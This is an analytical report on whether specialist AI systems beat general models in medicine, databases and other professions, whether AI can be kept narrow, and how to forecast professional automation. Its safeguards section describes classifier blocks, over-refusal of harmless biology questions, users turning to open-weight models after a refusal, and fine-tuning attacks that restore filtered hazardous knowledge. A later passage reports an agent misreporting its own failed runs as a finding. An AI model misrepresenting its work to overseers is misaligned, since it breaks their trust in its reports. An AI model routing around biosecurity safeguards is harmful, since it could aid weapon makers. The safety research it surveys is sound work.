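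Without any fine-tuning, Comet generally matched or beat models built for a single task, such as regressions and decision trees, on a set of 78 tasks. The single-task models outperformed it on some, including every diagnosis prediction for patients treated for high cholesterol. Larger versions of Comet did better than smaller ones.

Within medicine, a broad model has caught up with narrow ones, much as general language models have in other fields. But Comet is still a specialist system that can't do general tasks such as writing an email. It also improves with scale, as Sutton's argument would predict. Scaling it much further may be hard because the largest version, with only 1 billion parameters, was already trained on about 11 passes through the data.

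### Brain scans

NeuroVFM, which the University of Michigan trained on its own MRI and CT scans of the head, beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at writing reports and picking out urgent scans, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026). Hospitals have plenty of these scans, but few are public because they can show a recognisable face, as *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) points out.

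In November 2026 the Michigan group released a successor, Neuro-VL, described in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026). The group trained it on nearly a million scans, each with a radiologist's report. They used general models to build it, with GPT-5 models turning the reports into questions and answers and a small version of Qwen serving as Neuro-VL's language component.

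Neuro-VL scored an average of 15.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 and 23.0 points higher than NeuroVFM on a test of 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it was. The scans came from Michigan and 24 public datasets. On children's scans, Neuro-VL's lead over GPT-5.4 was 27 points.

These figures also put GPT-5.4 about 7 points ahead of NeuroVFM, the specialist that had beaten GPT-5. NeuroVFM's earlier wins were on different tasks, reports and triage, but this looks like the usual pattern of a general model overtaking a specialist that nobody had rebuilt. Michigan then rebuilt its specialist and regained the lead. OpenAI had released several newer models by November, so the lead over the best general model may already be smaller than 15.9 points.

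Neuro-VL was also much harder to mislead. The researchers gave each model a correct or incorrect diagnosis before showing it a scan of a tumour or a stroke. GPT-5.4's interpretation fitted the true disease 99.6% of the time when the diagnosis was correct, but only 44.5% when it was wrong. Neuro-VL fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. That is a big practical advantage, because doctors often send a scan with a suspected diagnosis. But Neuro-VL's developers had trained it on examples of false premises, and another developer could do the same for a general model without new brain scans.

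### Other scans and heart tracings

General models have improved quickly on scans of the whole body. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five AI models on 50 difficult cases, and GPT-5 did best. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 30% for GPT-5, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months after the first results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through its website and an average of 57% through its API.

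The second version has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

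The models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the frontier models, and they tried to answer nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. So medical training doesn't guarantee a lead, even on images. Neuro-VL's advantage probably comes from training on a huge number of scans of one part of the body.

*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested how well AI models can check whether medical images line up. Only the newest frontier models did well in most of the tests. Locally fine-tuned models matched or beat these frontier models on the task they had been fine-tuned for, but generalised less well to other tasks.

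Electrocardiograms (ECGs) seem to be harder for general models. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 13 kinds of task from a Shanghai hospital. The models averaged 86 out of 100 for putting a patient's test reports in order, but only 17 for interpreting ECG images. The low ECG score may partly reflect a problem with the benchmark, because the models also averaged 17% on ethics questions with five options. That is worse than guessing, so the answer key may contain errors.

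*ECG-R1* (2026) compared general models with dedicated ECG systems, which CardioBench didn't do. On five sets of tracings, general models from the big developers were close to random at detecting abnormalities, and models trained on ECGs did far better. Those results are from February 2026 and may not hold for models released since, given how fast Gemini improved on scans.

### Protein structures

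AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had measured over several decades and put in a public database. Its output is a long list of coordinates, which a model is unlikely to learn to produce from reading biology papers.

A general model with the right tools can run AlphaFold, as a biologist would, so asking which of the two is better at protein structures partly amounts to comparing a user with a tool.

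### Database queries

Bridgewater's second experiment with Thinking Machines is about an ordinary office task, and its answers are easier to check than those in the firm's document-sorting work. The task is to turn an analyst's question in English, such as which customers spent the most last year, into SQL, the language most databases use. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to do this.

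They first checked 2,500 examples from BIRD, a popular training set, and found that more than half had incorrect reference queries. OpenAI's o3 caught only about a quarter of the errors that human experts flagged. After training on the corrected examples, their model scored 88.6%, already ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

Two changes to the reward raised this to 91.4%. The usual method rewards any query that returns the right answer from one database, but a wrong query can do that by luck. For example, a query that averages item prices instead of order totals gives the right answer if every order contains one item. In a trial run, a third of the rewards went to queries that weren't equivalent to the correct one, so the researchers reduced the reward for such queries. They also penalised the model for ignoring definitions in the question, for example by counting food with a little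 sodium as "sodium-free" when the instructions said zero.

With a vote among 16 attempts, the model scored 92.97%, just above the human score of 92.96%. This is weak evidence that it equals people, because the human score is for the original BIRD and the model's is for a corrected version. The researchers had found errors in more than half of the original test questions, so people might also score higher on the corrected version.

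The trained model cost 12% to 15% as much as the two frontier models. A firm with a million queries a month would pay $35,000 for a single attempt at each, or $560,000 for the 16-way vote. The vote would get about 16,000 more queries right, at roughly $33 per additional correct answer, so many firms would probably settle for the single attempt.

### What keeps a specialist ahead

| System | Training data | Where the right answers came from | Input |
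|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | Private records and public text | Mostly what later happened to the patient | Text |
| Comet | Private | Later events in the same record | Coded events |
| Neuro-VL | Private | Radiologists' reports | Scans |
| AlphaFold | Public | Laboratory measurements | Amino acid sequences |
| Bridgewater's query model | Public | Queries that experts had corrected | Text |

Private data and non-text inputs both help a specialist, but neither is necessary, since the query model had neither. They also aren't sufficient together, because NeuroVFM had both and still fell behind GPT-5.4.

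All five systems learned from a large supply of right answers that ordinary text doesn't contain. For Lang1 and AlphaFold, those answers were observed facts rather than expert opinions, so the models could in principle become better than the experts. Neuro-VL learned from radiologists' reports, so it may also have learned some of their mistakes.

How long each lead lasts probably depends on who can get those answers. Bridgewater's researchers published their corrected examples, so any developer can now train a general model on them, and I expect that lead in accuracy to disappear first. NYU's records are much harder to obtain. A general developer could pay hospitals for access, but it would have to deal with privacy rules and persuade each hospital that the deal was worthwhile.

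Purpose-built models may keep their cost advantage longer than their accuracy advantage. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the computing for Lang1's pre-training cost about $180,000, which a large hospital system can afford. Once trained, a model this small can quickly score every new patient without any records leaving the hospital. General models are getting cheaper too, but a hospital that needs only five predictions has little reason to pay for abilities it won't use.

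### Are these wins about professional expertise?

Perhaps no human professional predicts readmissions from hundreds of thousands of records. A doctor decides whether a patient is well enough to go home, but rarely estimates the percentage chance that the patient will return, and may never hear about a readmission to another hospital. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that is poor training for intuition. Lang1, like the simple formulas that beat clinicians at such predictions, hasn't learned to practise medicine. Its win over general models shows that general capability and published knowledge aren't enough for this task, but they probably aren't enough for doctors either.

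The database model is a better test because analysts write queries for a living, but its results give only limited support to the specialised-expertise view. Teaching the model to follow the definitions it had been given helped, but that skill is part of general capability. Correct examples helped more, and may have taught the model some of the procedural skill of turning a vague question into a precise one.

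Reading scans is the best evidence here for the view that expertise is specialised. Radiologists do it every day and learn it by looking at thousands of images, and GPT-5.4 trailed a much smaller model trained on a million scans. But the two models were almost equally accurate on the 200 harder cases, which suggests that general models can also acquire much of this skill, perhaps because their developers are buying more medical images.

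Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon take over. According to The Decoder, he later had to back away from this prediction because he had treated the profession as if it were only image analysis.

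## Can an AI system be kept narrow and still do professional work?

Most of the purpose-built systems that still beat general models do one job, such as reading brain scans or predicting readmissions. Some researchers and executives think powerful AI would be safer if it stayed that narrow. A hospital can test a scan reader on thousands of scans like the ones it will read, and if the software fails, a patient gets a wrong reading. But nobody can list everything people might ask a general model to do. A model with knowledge of medicine, programming and chemistry could also cause harm in a field its testers never thought to check.

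### Three proposals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested looking at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems do. He objected that researchers usually pictured very advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent with goals. He expected "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that together could automate any human task. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that does a set task with limited resources and time. Sotala's example is superhuman translation, which would require detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science. One of Drexler's services may therefore need broad knowledge even if it does only one narrow task.

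In Drexler's framework, generality comes from automating research and development, so that software can build a new service whenever someone needs one. He calls this "general intelligence" in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). Four years later he thought the framework fitted AI development quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from what he had anticipated. It seems to fit less well on whether AI systems stay narrow, because one general model now provides thousands of services.

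*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) argues that humanity should "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence means AI that goes far beyond them. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* proposes building many other kinds of AI that remain human tools. Aguirre worries mainly about systems that are smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. If the danger requires all three, a developer could give up autonomy and keep the breadth, so a tool AI need not be narrow. His later essay, *Control Inversion*, is also about agents. According to the *Keep the Future Human* website, it argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it.

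Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, comes closest to asking for narrow systems. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes extremely capable AI that tends towards one domain and has limited autonomy. He expects a series of such systems to be easier to align and contain than one unlimited system, and gives medicine as the main example. But another of his examples, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and cope with everyday life, is very broad.

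### Microsoft's medical system

Suleyman's evidence for medicine is MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of doctors from the diagnosis experiments. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for a general model.

Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026. In the Korean article *"Better Than a Doctor"*, Park (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases. General physicians got 22% right without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, though hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. Suleyman called the result an important step towards medical superintelligence.

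Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors at Diagnosing Complex Cases* that much of the improvement came from stronger base models. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Fireworks AI also tested GPT-5.5 on legal work. So the best-known example of a domain-specific superintelligence is a general model that Microsoft has told to behave like a group of doctors. That may be a good way to limit what the system does, but GPT-5.5 keeps all its other capabilities, so the example gives little support to the claim that medical superintelligence would be easier to contain.

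Microsoft's other plans also start from broad models. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, the head of Microsoft's superintelligence team, wants to build the company's own frontier models and tune them for particular industries. Microsoft is also developing a frontier model for health care with the Mayo Clinic (Olsen, 2026, *Mayo's latest AI bet*). If the companies train that model mostly on medical data, it would test Suleyman's idea much better than MAI-DxO does.

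### The argument from competition

If the general-capability view is right, narrow professional AI has a commercial problem. The argument goes like this:

1. A good doctor's performance depends mostly on general capability and published medical knowledge.
2. An AI system with enough general capability for medicine therefore has most of what a lawyer or chemist needs, and the published knowledge of those fields is cheap to add.
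3. A developer who wants the system to be good only at medicine must leave out training that would have made it a better doctor, or pay to remove abilities afterwards.
4. Buyers prefer the better or more versatile system, so developers who keep their systems narrow lose customers.

The third step of the argument has the least evidence. Training in medicine improved one model's work in law and finance, but the argument depends on the reverse, that training in law or chemistry improves a model's work in medicine. Nobody has tested this by comparing models trained from scratch. NYU's hospital model is a hint that it may be true, because even its developers trained it mostly on internet text.

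The argument can hold without that step, because a general model lets a developer spread training costs across professions. Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion and the extra training for each profession costs $20 million. Serving ten professions with one base model then costs $1.2 billion, while building ten separate models from scratch costs $10.2 billion, unless a narrow model can reach the same standard with a much smaller run. Even if breadth did not improve performance, the developer of the general model could charge far less.

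The fourth step is right about models but not about products. Many doctors use OpenEvidence and law firms pay for Harvey, so professionals like products designed for their field. They want good citations, a suitable layout and access to their files. None of these requires the underlying model to be limited to one field.

Suleyman accepts part of the argument, writing that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together. Aguirre wants limits that apply to everyone, which would take the choice away from buyers. He concedes in Keep The Future Human that this would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think", and expects the limits to leave room for an enormous AI industry.

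Drexler's services face a slightly different commercial problem, which is that somebody has to decide which tasks to set them. A collection of these services can do the same productive work as an agent, but an owner who only wants to make money may prefer an agent that can pursue that goal in any way it finds, with hardly any supervision.

### Narrow tools and specialised models

Scientific systems are the best evidence that powerful AI can be narrow. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and has no legal knowledge for its developers to remove, because it never learned from ordinary text. But it does only one task in a biologist's job, and the biologist still chooses the protein and decides what to do with the prediction. Comet, which makes predictions about patients, likewise does only part of a professional's job. A hospital could use many such tools and leave the general part of the work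 to its doctors. This would be fairly safe, but it would save much less of the doctors' time than an AI doctor would.

Cheap specialist models are weaker evidence than they appear that a narrow AI system can do professional work. Bridgewater's database model was cheaper and more accurate than frontier models, so a firm has good reason to buy it. But it is Kimi K2.6 with extra training, which probably left most of Kimi's knowledge of chemistry and programming intact. The same goes for Harvey's Tenet. These models are specialised but not narrow, so a safety tester would have to examine them almost as widely as the models they came from.

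A developer can also limit a system's tools, permissions and tasks without reducing its abilities. A hospital might let a general model read patients' records and suggest tests, but require a doctor to order them and block the model from email and the internet. The model would then have few ways to carry out a bad plan. It could still give staff dangerous advice or persuade them to do what it can't. The hospital would also have to enforce the limits in software, because agents given only a handbook of rules sometimes broke them.

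| Where the limit is | Example | What the system could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities the model never learned | AlphaFold | Only its own task |
| Knowledge removed from the training data | Models trained on filtered text | Learn the missing facts from documents or further training |
| Questions the developer allows | Claude Fable 5.2 | Answer forbidden questions if someone gets past the safeguards |
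| The task and tools | MAI-DxO | Anything its base model can do, in a different set-up |

### One model with two sets of permissions

Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

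Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes how the limits worked in an earlier version. Small AI systems called classifiers checked requests for signs of danger. When one flagged a request, the older and weaker Opus 5 answered it instead of Fable 5. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks and might significantly help a would-be weapon maker, so the classifiers initially stopped nearly every question about biology. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate safe from dangerous content, which cut blocks by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but virology and toxicology stayed largely off limits.

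Such blocks annoy so many people because harmless questions far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, 100 of which are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others will block 99 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Reducing the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 7,500. The line between dangerous and harmless work is also hard to draw in principle, because a company that develops a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it wants to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

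Professionals who run into these blocks can go elsewhere. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a question about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells in a patient's sample to make the microbes' DNA easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave 75% to the older Claude Opus 5 and 85% to both Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download the weights of the last two, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

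This was one question and one judge, so it is weak evidence of which model is best at biology, but it does show the commercial pressure on a developer that sets limits alone. Permissions also don't work the same way on downloadable models, because anyone with the weights can run them without the developer's classifiers and train away refusals. For those models, a developer who wants a lasting limit has to change what the model knows.

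### Filtering hazardous biology from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model could lack knowledge of one dangerous part of biology and otherwise be normal. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model, and for the others they removed documents about topics such as making viruses more dangerous.

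A simple program first searched each document for words from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked those documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

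The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions. The table shows percentages. The gentler filter in the last column used the classifier only in the final stage of training.

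| | No filter | Strictest filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

On multiple-choice questions, the filters removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. When the models couldn't compare answers, the strictest filter removed all of that lead. General performance hardly changed. Nearly all of the small rise in the last column comes from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models more capable.

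The missing knowledge was also hard to put back through training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The knowledge was still far harder to restore than in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training, a method that attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker may have more trouble finding good text than computing power. The researchers' dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

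Giving the models the information directly was much more effective. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included in their input. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

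This weakness may be less serious than it looks, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. The models could therefore answer them by reading, without being able to do virology. In the experiments on medical diagnosis, small models with access to the literature still did badly when they had to think of the disease themselves. A filtered model might have similar trouble planning an experiment, even with every relevant paper available. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model.

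For models that stay on a company's servers, they suggest making use of the weakness. A developer could filter the dangerous knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database and let only trusted users' models look it up. Unlike with Anthropic's arrangement, a thief who stole the model wouldn't get the dangerous knowledge. The trusted users might get worse answers, though, if looking facts up is a poor substitute for having learned them.

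Filtering of this kind produces a broad model with a small gap in its knowledge, not a narrow model. That may be all that most people who worry about misuse need, since an AI doctor that knows contract law isn't very dangerous. It is harder to choose what to remove when the profession needs the dangerous facts. An infectious disease specialist has to know how viruses spread, and even the less strict filter removed about 5% of documents in the final stage of training. The models in this study were also far too small to do professional work, so their steady general scores don't show that a frontier model would lose no general ability.

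### What each view of expertise predicts

| | General-capability view | Specialised-expertise view | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one profession only | A weaker professional than broad training would produce | Little loss, because most of the skill comes from the field itself | None at frontier scale |
| Removing a field's published facts | General ability survives, and documents make up for most of the loss | General ability survives, but documents can't supply the skill | General scores survived, and documents were enough for easy questions |
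| Limiting access | The model could do forbidden work well as soon as someone lifted the limit | The model would still lack the practical skill for much of that work | Fable 5 beat experts at some biology tasks |

Fable 5's results in biology only weakly support the general-capability view, because Anthropic may have bought a lot of expert biology data, as AI companies have in law and finance. If so, the model is dangerous without its safeguards partly because Anthropic trained it in biology, and a developer could avoid some of the danger by not buying such data.

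The specialised-expertise view offers more hope to people who want narrow AI. If much of a chemist's skill comes from practice in chemistry, a system trained to be a doctor won't become a good chemist by accident, so its developer has less to remove. On the general-capability view, a developer can remove the chemistry facts, but a capable model can recover them just by reading the right documents.

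The filtering study doesn't distinguish between the two views, because both predict that general scores would survive and neither implies that a model should fail trivial questions when the text it is given contains the answer. A harder test could use a safe subject such as dermatology. Researchers could train two larger models, one without any dermatology, then give both the same dermatology textbooks and a set of open-ended cases. If the filtered model nearly caught up, it would have lacked mostly published facts. If it stayed far behind, filtering would be a stronger safeguard than the questions about abstracts suggest.

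## Should professional automation be forecast from general trends or one profession at a time?

Developers mostly adapt broad models to professional work instead of building narrow ones, so one new model can change what AI does in many professions at once. Forecasters might therefore predict a profession's automation from the progress of AI in general. They could instead look at the work its members do each day and judge how much of it AI could take over.

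### Extrapolating a general trend

A trend-based forecast starts with a general measure of AI capability, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and extends its past growth to a future date. The forecaster then uses models scored on both the index and a professional test to estimate which professional score goes with each index value, and from that predicts the professional score at that date. Finally, the forecaster adds a delay for adoption, because firms take time to buy new software and learn to trust it.

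Instead of an index, some forecasters use the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an evaluation nonprofit, measures this. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has AI agents try the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half of the time. The horizon measures difficulty in terms of human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

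*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. After another year at that pace, the horizon would be ten times longer, or about 400 hours. If the horizon in some profession were 100 times shorter than in software, that profession would be only two years behind, because a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. If horizons doubled every seven months, the long-run pace in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it would be almost four years behind.

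This arithmetic turns huge differences between professions into short delays. It works only if every profession's horizon grows at about the same rate, which we would expect if the general-capability view were right. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, and benchmark scores tend to rise together, but most of that evidence comes from tests with clear right answers.

### Judging one task at a time

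A task-based forecast starts with a list of an occupation's tasks, often from O*NET, a US government database. Someone judges whether AI can do each task now or will be able to by some date. The forecaster then weights the tasks by how much time they take and adds up the results.

This method suits the specialised-expertise view because it allows for AI that drafts contracts well but negotiates them badly. But it can miss the knowledge that matters most on this view. A task list might include "prepare tax returns" but omit knowing which client always forgets to mention a rental property. A forecaster who holds the general-capability view could also use task lists, but would expect AI to become capable of most tasks at about the same time.

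### What past forecasts got wrong

The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With help from machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations from nine job characteristics, including originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

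Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of being automatable, and lawyers 3.5%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.3 million accountants and auditors in 2012 and about 1.6 million in 2024. That growth doesn't refute the forecast by itself, since Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many jobs would disappear. But they seem to have overestimated what computers could do in accounting and underestimated it in law. AI agents still fail most realistic tax assignments, while AI products outscored lawyers at legal research in 2025.

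Frey and Osborne also judged whole occupations, although people with the same job title do different things. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks and estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, assessed jobs task by task. People and GPT-4 labelled a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time it took without loss of quality. Around 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

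The labelling instructions assumed a model that could handle about 2,000 words of input, a limit that was out of date within a year or so. Another weakness was that most of the human labellers didn't work in the occupations they were judging. Eloundou and colleagues gave no dates and did not predict job losses, so readers who treated exposure as a forecast of unemployment were making their own inference from tasks to jobs.

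In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was too optimistic, because even after ten years the best general models scored below radiologists on hard cases.

Hinton's bigger mistakes were listing far too few of a radiologist's tasks and ignoring demand. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. She also reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after adjusting for the roughly 36% rise in consumer prices. If reading a scan gets faster and cheaper, doctors may order more scans.

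Trend-based forecasts have a shorter record, and one of them erred in the opposite direction from Hinton's, by underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By November the longest horizon was around a working week, near the top of her range. She had extended the trend and raised the result a little, but progress sped up. Her forecast also covered only software tasks, so it didn't depend on the steps Hinton got wrong.

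### How precise are time horizons?

The time horizons are very imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In the version of the tests that METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates (METR, 2026).

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that doubling times changed by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by just over four months. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better people, which could bias the doubling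 time too.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with reading the trend as steady progress. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

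For professional work, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its tasks are self-contained and its human testers are more like new hires than experienced staff, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what someone who knows the firm does in a day.

METR added more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

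Results differ a lot between tasks, even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. He estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. The ratio is rough because he derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index instead of measuring it. If the ratio stayed constant, real work would lag benchmarks by about two years.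 Naam finds the ratio is growing, which would be a serious problem for trend-based forecasts.

### Tests built from professional work

Forecasters can avoid some of this by starting from tests that resemble the job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work from professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, an expert sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and ranks them. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

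GDPval gives the model a defined assignment and the necessary files, so this result doesn't establish near-complete automation. A win also means only that an expert preferred the model's work, and some of the other 15% could be bad enough to get a firm sued.

APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. To pass a task, an agent must find what it needs among a project's files and meet every grading criterion. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

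| Test | What counts as success | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert ranks the work level with or above a professional's | 84.9% | April 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Every criterion met on the first attempt | 24.0% | January 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work | 2.5% | October 2025 |

The last two figures are for the first models tested, which developers have since replaced several times, so the scores are probably much too low for late 2026. But newer tests also give low scores. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes one from UC Berkeley in July. In another, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12% across 11 high-value fields, including law and finance. GDPx includes very hard work by design, so 12% isn't an estimate of how much of an ordinary lawyer's job AI can do.

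The shape of the trend also depends on the test. METR's horizons grow exponentially, while GDPval scores rose roughly linearly up to 2025. A percentage can't grow linearly past 100, so a forecaster can't use either pattern to predict when the last few failures will disappear.

### Why nearly right can still mean failure

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI agents tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top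 of Epoch AI's index still didn't meet the standard for employees.

If a task has 50 essential criteria and a model meets each independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting them all is that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 50 |
|---|---|
| 92% | 2% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

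If a model's error rate halves every year, the average share of criteria it meets rises from 96% to 99% in two years. Over the same period, the share of tasks it finishes by meeting every criterion rises from 13% to 61%. Someone tracking only finished tasks would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even though the error rate fell steadily. As a rule of thumb, halving a small error rate raises the share of finished tasks to its square root.

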